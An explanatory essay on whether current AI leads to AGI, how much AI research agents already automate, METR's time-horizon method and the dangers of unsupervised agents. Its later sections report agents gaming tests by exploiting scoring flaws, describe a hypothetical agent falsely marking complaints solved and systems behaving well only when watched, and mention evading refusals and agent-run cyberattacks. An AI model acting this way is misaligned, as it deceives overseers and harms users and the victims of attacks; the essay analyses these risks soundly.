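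Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which would make them hard to forecast. Part of the apparent suddenness may come from how answers are scored. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time would get the whole answer right only about a third of the time. At 95% per digit, it would get the whole answer right 77% of the time, so a gradual improvement would more than double its all-or-nothing score. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found that the apparent jumps became smooth improvement under a finer measure.

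Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds a different kind of training. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. GPT-4 came out before this method spread, which may explain part of GPT-5's lead over it in on-the-spot reasoning, though the two models differ in other ways. The method depends on automatic checking, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a research question was worth asking. Mollick found Claude Fable 5.2 weak in that sort of judgement.

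### How much AI research do agents already do?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, the agents' total running time was still below the human total.

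Running time measures input, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds something. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have made the results look better. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag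 behind these figures.

On 17 September Anthropic published its own measure of AI involvement in its AI research and development. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90%. None of the work was at AL5.

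To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to grade that product's contribution. The rise from 1% to 26% could still be real, since a consistent bias would affect both figures, but the exact level deserves little trust until outsiders have repeated the exercise.

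People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The slowdown may well have gone with newer tools, but the trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports. METR (2026) made a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which used a staff survey as evidence about automated research. METR thought the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automates all of it.

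*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the available evidence can't settle where automated AI research is heading. Nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### When faster research makes research faster

Even real automation may speed up research less than the figures suggest, because the remaining human steps take up a growing share of the time. If a project needs nine hours of coding and one hour of review, and an agent reduces the coding time to zero, the project still takes an hour, so the speed-up is tenfold at most. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

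A stronger claim is that AI will improve AI in a self-sustaining loop. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. In their basic model, progress keeps accelerating, without any extra researchers or computing power, only if

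$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. $\dot A$ is the rate at which it improves.
- $C$ is the capability of the AI systems.
- Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity named first rises when the one named second rises by 1%.

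The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is usually well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first. The product measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which then find more algorithms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first term is 0.4, the elasticity of research with respect to capability is 0.8, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms is 0.5. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would gradually slow unless people kept adding researchers or chips. If the 0.8 elasticity were 1.4 instead, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself.

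Cunningham and colleagues put real data into the model and found that AI progress would accelerate itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. At constant rates, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a factor of about 4. They add that the 9% has recently been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it may be too high for the same reason that METR's developers were wrong.

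Missing the 15% threshold counts against an explosion, but not much against the generative path itself. Companies could still reach AGI without a self-sustaining loop by adding more chips, data and researchers. However, the same paper lists shortages of computing power for experiments, high-quality data and human researchers with good taste as possible bottlenecks.

### The objections

A language model stops learning when its training ends, so a correction that a user makes on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless some software saves it. A panel of 24 experienced researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, considered this a fundamental weakness. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems can't learn continuously,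 struggle with long-term planning and lack the kind of memory for events that people have. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is consistent with that finding. Simply retraining a model on each day's experience doesn't solve the problem, because models retrained on new data tend to forget what they knew (Nguyen, 2026, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*).

Supporters of the generative path reply that a harness can save notes for the model, and better memory management did help Astra in ARC-AGI-3. Notes work well for facts and plans, but it is less clear that they work for skills. A pianist who lost all memory of practising would gain little from a diary of which passages had gone badly. Experiments over weeks or months of real work could show whether written notes can replace lasting changes inside the model.

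Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, argues that models which generate text one piece at a time lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict what will happen if a glass slides off a table. He says that a system can't plan properly without one, and that current AI is not as smart as a household cat. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation and predicts general features rather than every detail. In a video of a tree in the wind, for example, it would predict that the tree will stay where it is but ignore the path of each leaf.

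LeCun's best evidence is that machines need much more practice than people, as in his example of teenagers learning to drive. His opponents reply that a network may have to build its own world model to predict text or video well. Nguyen describes a continuing debate over whether networks that play board games or generate video already have a partial world model. If they do, LeCun's objection is about how good the model is and how efficiently the network learned it, which is much weaker than claiming that generative systems can't have one.

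Gary Marcus argues that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies all these systems, is unreliable because it does well on cases that resemble its training data but fails unpredictably on others. Nguyen mentions models that can solve research-level mathematics problems yet rank 9.11 above 9.9. Sarma and colleagues also cite failures on unfamiliar tasks and inconsistent reasoning over several steps, but note that researchers disagree about whether these are basic limits or problems that further scaling will fix. The evidence since then has mostly gone against Marcus. Astra handled the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, at least in OpenAI's harness, and Mollick found few simple errors in Fable 5.2. Marcus's objection remains strongest where mistakes have serious consequences, because a system that fails unpredictably one time in fifty is hard to leave unsupervised even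 if it performs excellently on average.

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that produce fluent language from patterns in their training data without understanding it. Someone who had memorised thousands of Icelandic weather reports could write convincing new ones without knowing which word means rain. Bender argues that a language model is in that position with every word it uses, because it has learned the words' form but never encountered what they refer to.

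Whether this matters depends on what understanding is. Nguyen distinguishes several views. Behaviourists look only at what a system can do, functionalists ask whether the right processes are going on inside it, and others require a connection to the world through perception or action. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that large language models understand language the same way people do. Exam scores cannot settle his disagreement with Bender, because they disagree about what the scores prove. For most definitions of AGI, the dispute matters only if a lack of understanding eventually leads to failure at some task, in which case Bender's objection becomes the same as Marcus's.

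Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be cleanly separated. Definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks assume that thinking is a self-contained part of a person and that a machine could have it without the rest. Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, suggests that much of human intelligence lies in abilities people hardly notice. A surgeon's judgement, for instance, may depend partly on knowing how tissue feels. One reply is that people with severe paralysis can do outstanding intellectual work, but this doesn't fully answer her, because most of them have spent years perceiving and acting in the world, even if only through their eyes and ears.

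### Language models as one part of the answer

A third group of researchers, between the two camps, thinks that deep learning leads to AGI but that scaling alone is not enough. Sarma and colleagues call them "paradigm shift advocates". The more optimistic ones expect a few targeted innovations to be enough, such as new architectures or a better combination of neural networks with explicit logical rules. The more sceptical ones, in which Sarma and colleagues include Marcus, expect a more radical change. LeCun also belongs to this group, because he wants to keep neural networks but replace the generative method.

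The position is plausible but hard to refute. Today's agents already combine language models with search tools, stored notes and code that checks their answers. If one of them acquires a lasting memory next year and then meets a strict definition of AGI, supporters of scaling will call the memory an incremental improvement, while the middle group will call it the missing idea. The disagreement is testable only if both sides say beforehand which changes would count as new ideas.

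Automated research also gives those who hold the middle position less reason to expect a long delay. If the missing pieces are ordinary ideas, agents that run thousands of experiments might find them. Some sceptics answer that the systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them, because this takes conceptual leaps they can't reliably make. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that so far, since its agents did a great deal of coding and very little high-level planning. But that could also be because managers haven't handed over the planning yet.

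### Is generality the wrong goal?

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv (2026) reject AGI as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are not general, and only seem so to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution equipped people for a limited set of tasks that mattered to survival, and they adapt quickly within that set.

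The paper also argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy does better on a few tasks if it doesn't spread that energy over countless others. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. It then tests whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. It rejects Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible because the measure covers every computable environment, and definitions based on human ability as inconsistent because human ability isn't general.

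Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also take on useful tasks they can't. Its natural measure is how fast a system learns something new, which is close to Chollet's idea. They think this goal favours world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels. Language models already learn from text this way, so recommending self-supervised learning is not much of a change from current practice.

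Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the argument in 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

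That is true, but the no free lunch theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, and most of them are patternless problems that no one wants solved. Real problems share structure, and a learner that exploits it can do well on a huge variety of them. Legg and Hutter's formula already gives more weight to simple, regular environments for a similar reason. The new definition also leaves open what counts as "important", much as OpenAI's charter leaves open what counts as most economically valuable work. The paper's practical point still holds despite these objections. A company may get more use from a system that learns its particular business in a day than from one that passes tests in fifty subjects.

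### The AAAI survey, and predictions that failed

Critics of the idea that generative systems lead to AGI often cite a survey that the AAAI published in March 2025 with its panel's report. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics, 19% worked for companies, and about half were from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, although people often repeat the result as a verdict on language models. It also asked about scaling, so a respondent who expected one further breakthrough in an otherwise similar system could have answered "unlikely".

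The survey records opinion from before GPT-5, Astra and most of the research agents, so it would be a mistake to quote the 76% as what researchers think now. Many respondents were judging systems that could do much less than current ones, and a majority of academics may have had little experience of the unreleased models inside companies. Still, the respondents haven't been proved wrong, since no system clearly meets the stricter definitions of AGI.

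Some narrower predictions have failed. Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong as a forecast of performance, since most of the gains on MMLU and all of those on Humanity's Last Exam came later. LeCun's claim that AI systems can't plan or reason well is also hard to reconcile with Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3.

On the other side, forecasters relying on benchmark scores expected far better performance on real work than Naam found in the data from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In August, Claude wasn't doing any measured part of the company's research fully autonomously, though the predicted period has begun and has a few months left.

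### Facts, definitions and what would change minds

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three disputes: whether current methods are enough (capability), how fast capable AI would change the economy (diffusion), and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level (takeoff). Each mixes questions of fact and definition.

Most of the capability dispute is factual, because continual learning, world models and reliability on new tasks affect what a machine can do and so can be tested. Bender's argument about meaning and the argument against generality depend much more on what words such as "understanding" and "general" should mean. Mitchell's doubt is partly factual and partly about what such words mean.

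There is plenty of data on how quickly AI is spreading through the economy, but the two sides interpret it differently. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024. Part of the disagreement is over whether "adoption" means opening an account or reorganising a company. Believers in rapid change point out that electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity. They expect future AI systems to solve the problems of their own adoption, which no past technology could do. Sceptics answer that regulation, liability, factories and public opposition change more slowly than software.

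Definitions cause even more trouble in debates about takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff "fast" if this takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Both could be describing the same events, because AI's abilities might leap ahead inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changed.

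| Point of dispute | Observation that would favour the generative path or rapid change | Observation that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | After training runs that cost $10 billion or more, models reason reliably about causes and finish long, unfamiliar tasks | Such tasks still defeat the models despite far more computing power |
| Diffusion | Measured productivity rises across whole economies, and AI systems overcome obstacles to their own use | Use spreads widely for years but adds little to output |
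| Takeoff | AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research, and capabilities improve faster as a result | The share grows, but capabilities improve no faster than before |

Automating AI research may not lead to a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues warn that as discoveries become harder to make, companies may need more and more automation just to keep up the current pace. AI's share in research could then climb steeply while the pace of progress stayed the same.

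They also suggest that planners who assume a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's figures for August, the company was at 26% if "substantially automated" means that Claude leads the work, and above 90% if it means that Claude does large parts of it under close direction.

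## How much can AI systems do without human intervention?

Even the research that Claude leads at Anthropic has a human supervisor. Whether the company could do without one depends on how long an agent can work before making a serious mistake and whether anyone can undo that mistake.

### Grades of autonomy

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. An agent can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. For example, a program that reorders printer paper every Friday needs no guidance but never learns.

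A common way to grade an AI system's autonomy is by the role a person plays in its decisions. Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to reorder drugs. If a pharmacist has to approve every order, the pharmacist is in the loop. If orders go out automatically but the pharmacist can monitor and cancel them, the pharmacist is on the loop. If the pharmacist learns about the orders only when the boxes arrive, the pharmacist is out of the loop. The same model could be used in all three cases with only its permissions changed, although agents have sometimes exceeded their permissions.

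Epoch AI's AL0–AL5 scale, which Anthropic used to rate its own research, has finer steps. It grades pieces of work, so one model can work at several levels on the same day. In August Claude worked at AL4 on some of Anthropic's tasks and at AL3, under closer direction, on many others. The two ways of grading don't match exactly, because the human supervision at AL4 could mean approving each important step or just monitoring the results.

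Neither scale measures how good the supervision is. Someone who approves 300 requests a day without reading them is still formally in the loop. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Human attention is also limited, and at busy times two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

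### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and the researchers record how long the successful ones take. The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours altogether. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
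2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. Automatic scoring turns every attempt into a success or a failure.
3. For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions.

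The curve is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

- $p$ is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- $t$ is the time that successful people typically take. METR uses the geometric mean, so one very slow person doesn't distort it much.
- $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half.
- $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

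Because of the logarithms, only ratios between times matter, so going from a one-hour to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

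### A worked example

METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, were about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to determine the curve. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The longer time is 5.16 times the shorter one, and the logarithm of 5.16 is 1.641. Therefore

$$\beta=\frac{1.386}{1.641}\approx 0.845$$

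With that slope and a horizon of exactly 16 hours, the formula gives a success rate for a task of any length.

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

Only the 80% and 50% rows come from METR's estimates. The other rows illustrate the shape of the curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the 50% figure is at that limit and the 40-hour figure is beyond it.

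The estimates at the short end are no more reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a fault in the test, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. Small differences in the inputs also matter. Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would change the 4 minutes in the top row to almost 10.

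METR's formula may also be wrong about short tasks. It assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was therefore not much harder for the systems than a 4-minute one, whereas METR's formula treats it as considerably harder.

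There is stronger evidence that the tasks AI systems usually complete are much shorter than those they complete only some of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeded 50% of the time.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

In the original data, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new tasks and 109 days on the old ones. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

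The horizon will be 3.3 times as long in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 17 times as long if it doubles every 89 days.

Part of the dispute is over which years to count. A trend line through all models since 2019 shows slower growth, while one through only the newest models relies on few points and may reflect one good year rather than a lasting change. The choice of tasks matters too. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks, but about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software. Programming may also show AI at its best, since AI companies put so much effort into it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of them were weaker. It found similar exponential trends in these areas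 but very different time horizons.

The growth rate nevertheless seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact even when they come from only a few people. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate is less sensitive because an error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. The check couldn't rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate as well.

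A newer difficulty is that an agent may cheat, passing a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, 15 of them by cheating, its success rate is 60% when cheating counts as success, 45% when it counts as failure, and 53% when the reviewers discard those runs. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 varied with this choice, and METR did not consider them robust.

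METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added tasks that take people far longer and tasks without a single right answer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where they needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though the staff may be a demanding audience for proposals in their own speciality. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests involved the kind of work a research organisation would most need to hand over if it wanted agents to run projects by themselves.

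### Unsupervised work inside AI companies

OpenAI published figures on 18 November for how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, people still had to help with, redo or abandon more than half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones.

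The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's August to October figures for specific tasks and broader categories, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
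| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. If they learn not to delegate tasks that agents can't do, the success rate rises even though the agents are no better. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar. Someone has to find those mistakes first, so the work may still need human intervention after an agent delivers it.

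People also still supply most of the important ideas. The researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some ideas came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models.

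METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its research and published its findings on 5 November. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff with access to the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier trial of software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge such effects. Outsiders cannot check all the evidence because the published report was heavily redacted.

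### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task could be before agents' success rate fell below 80%. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths that forecasters infer from a general index of AI ability were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

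Much of the gap may come from the people used for comparison. METR's timed participants were skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes an experienced researcher 16 minutes could therefore take a newcomer well over an hour. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam knows about this problem but thinks it can't explain so large a gap.

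The rest could come from real work being messier than the tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can mark, while a real assignment may depend on an old conversation or on what a colleague will accept. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original set, even after the researchers allowed for task length. METR also reports that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test did. Software can pass every test and still be so badly written that nobody wants to maintain it. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones, so messiness may delay agents without stopping their progress.

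Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 fit this pattern, because its mistakes in longer projects were mostly errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Businesses could use an agent with that score to prepare work for employees, but if a company let it run invoicing alone, it would probably make many mistakes that affected customers.

### When is a 50% success rate enough?

A 50% success rate can be very useful when results are easy to check and failure does no damage. A programmer can ask an AI system to fix a bug, run the tests, discard a bad attempt and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time.

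Real attempts are not independent, however. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent that, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% chance per attempt, three attempts would raise overall success from 50% to only about 62%, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the agent can't do.

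The calculation changes when nobody can undo a failure. Let $G$ be the gain from a success and $L$ the loss from a failure. Using the agent pays on average only if

$$pG>(1-p)L$$

At a 50% success rate, using an AI system is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure, $L$, is smaller than the gain from a success, $G$. At 99%, $L$ can be up to 99 times as large as $G$. If a draft has to be discarded, $L$ is a few minutes of computing time. If the system gives a wrong dose of medicine or deletes an archive that has no backup, $L$ may be thousands of times larger than $G$, and then even a 99% success rate is too low.

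Long tasks are harder to complete reliably because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without an error. It can still succeed if it notices and corrects its errors, as newer agents often do. That ability is part of why time horizons have grown, but it doesn't help when an error can't be undone.

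The time horizon also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that it had given up too early in 16 of them. An agent that gives up wastes some time, while one that wipes the wrong disk may destroy years of work, but the success rate counts each as one failure. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent take irreversible actions would need to know how often it makes destructive mistakes.

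## Why would AI acting without human intervention be dangerous?

An unsupervised agent can do harm by taking one destructive action, repeating a small mistake thousands of times, pursuing an aim nobody intended, or carrying out a harmful order exactly as given. People can also slowly lose the ability to check such systems, even if none has misbehaved. These dangers need different remedies. For example, training an agent to follow instructions exactly makes it less likely to pursue an unintended aim, but also makes it more useful to a criminal.

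### Errors at machine speed

Suppose an organisation gives software a job that people used to do case by case, and the software contains a mistake. It repeats that mistake in every similar case. Because it works faster than anyone checks, wrong decisions accumulate, and other offices may rely on them before a complaint or audit exposes the problem.

The number of wrong decisions is roughly the decisions made per hour, times the error rate, times the hours until someone steps in. A clerk who decides 5 claims an hour and gets 1% of them wrong makes two errors in a 40-hour week. An agent with the same error rate that decides 1,000 claims an hour, day and night, makes 1,680 errors a week. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, unlike different clerks, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

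An automated system can keep causing harm after people notice an error if nobody with the power to stop it does so. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, failed in this way using only simple arithmetic. The software took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had honestly reported no income and claimed benefits. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches between tax records and reported income a year by hand, while the automated scheme handled up to 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Newspapers were reporting complaints by early 2017, but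 the government kept using the method for almost three more years.

### Misalignment

A misaligned system pursues an aim that its developers or users did not intend. "Aim" here means a result that the system's actions keep working toward, and doesn't imply feelings. Misalignment arises because developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as passing a test. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, including tricks. Later, the system meets a situation in which a trick no longer does the intended job, and it has the tools to use the trick anyway.

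A company might reward an AI customer-service agent for every complaint it closes. The agent can close a complaint by solving the customer's problem or, with less work, by falsely marking it as solved. It has to solve the problem if a supervisor reads each case, but not if it controls the records and nobody reads them.

AI agents already behave like this. In 2025 METR used models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, to catalogue cases in which they cheated on its tests. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the models were aware that cheating went against what users wanted and did it anyway. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that rewarded clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended goals. Nine of the 295 submissions won awards. The contest can't show how common such behaviour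 is, because the participants went looking for it.

Chasing a good score is a fairly shallow kind of misalignment. Some researchers fear a deeper kind, in which a system has a lasting aim of its own and behaves well only while it expects people to be watching. Such a system could pass ordinary tests without revealing that aim.

### Misuse

In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user intends harm. A large harmful project takes a lot of work, so its organisers have always needed helpers, who can refuse, talk to the police or do the job badly. When AI agents take over the work, fewer people are in a position to stop the project. Gubrud worried about this in armies, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fight.

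If each helper independently has a 2% chance of refusing or informing, a plan that needs 100 people has about a 13% chance that nobody does either, while a plan that needs five has about a 90% chance. Real helpers influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but smaller conspiracies are safer for the conspirators.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which restores some of the reluctance that human helpers had. A user can get around the refusals by splitting the project into pieces that look innocent, or by using a model that someone has modified so that it no longer refuses.

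AI agents may already be doing much of the work in some cyberattacks. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data. According to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026), in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent that was seeking credentials for its cloud services, and related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. Before calling such an attack misuse, investigators now have to establish that a person ordered it, which they could have assumed a few years ago.

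### Gradual loss of oversight

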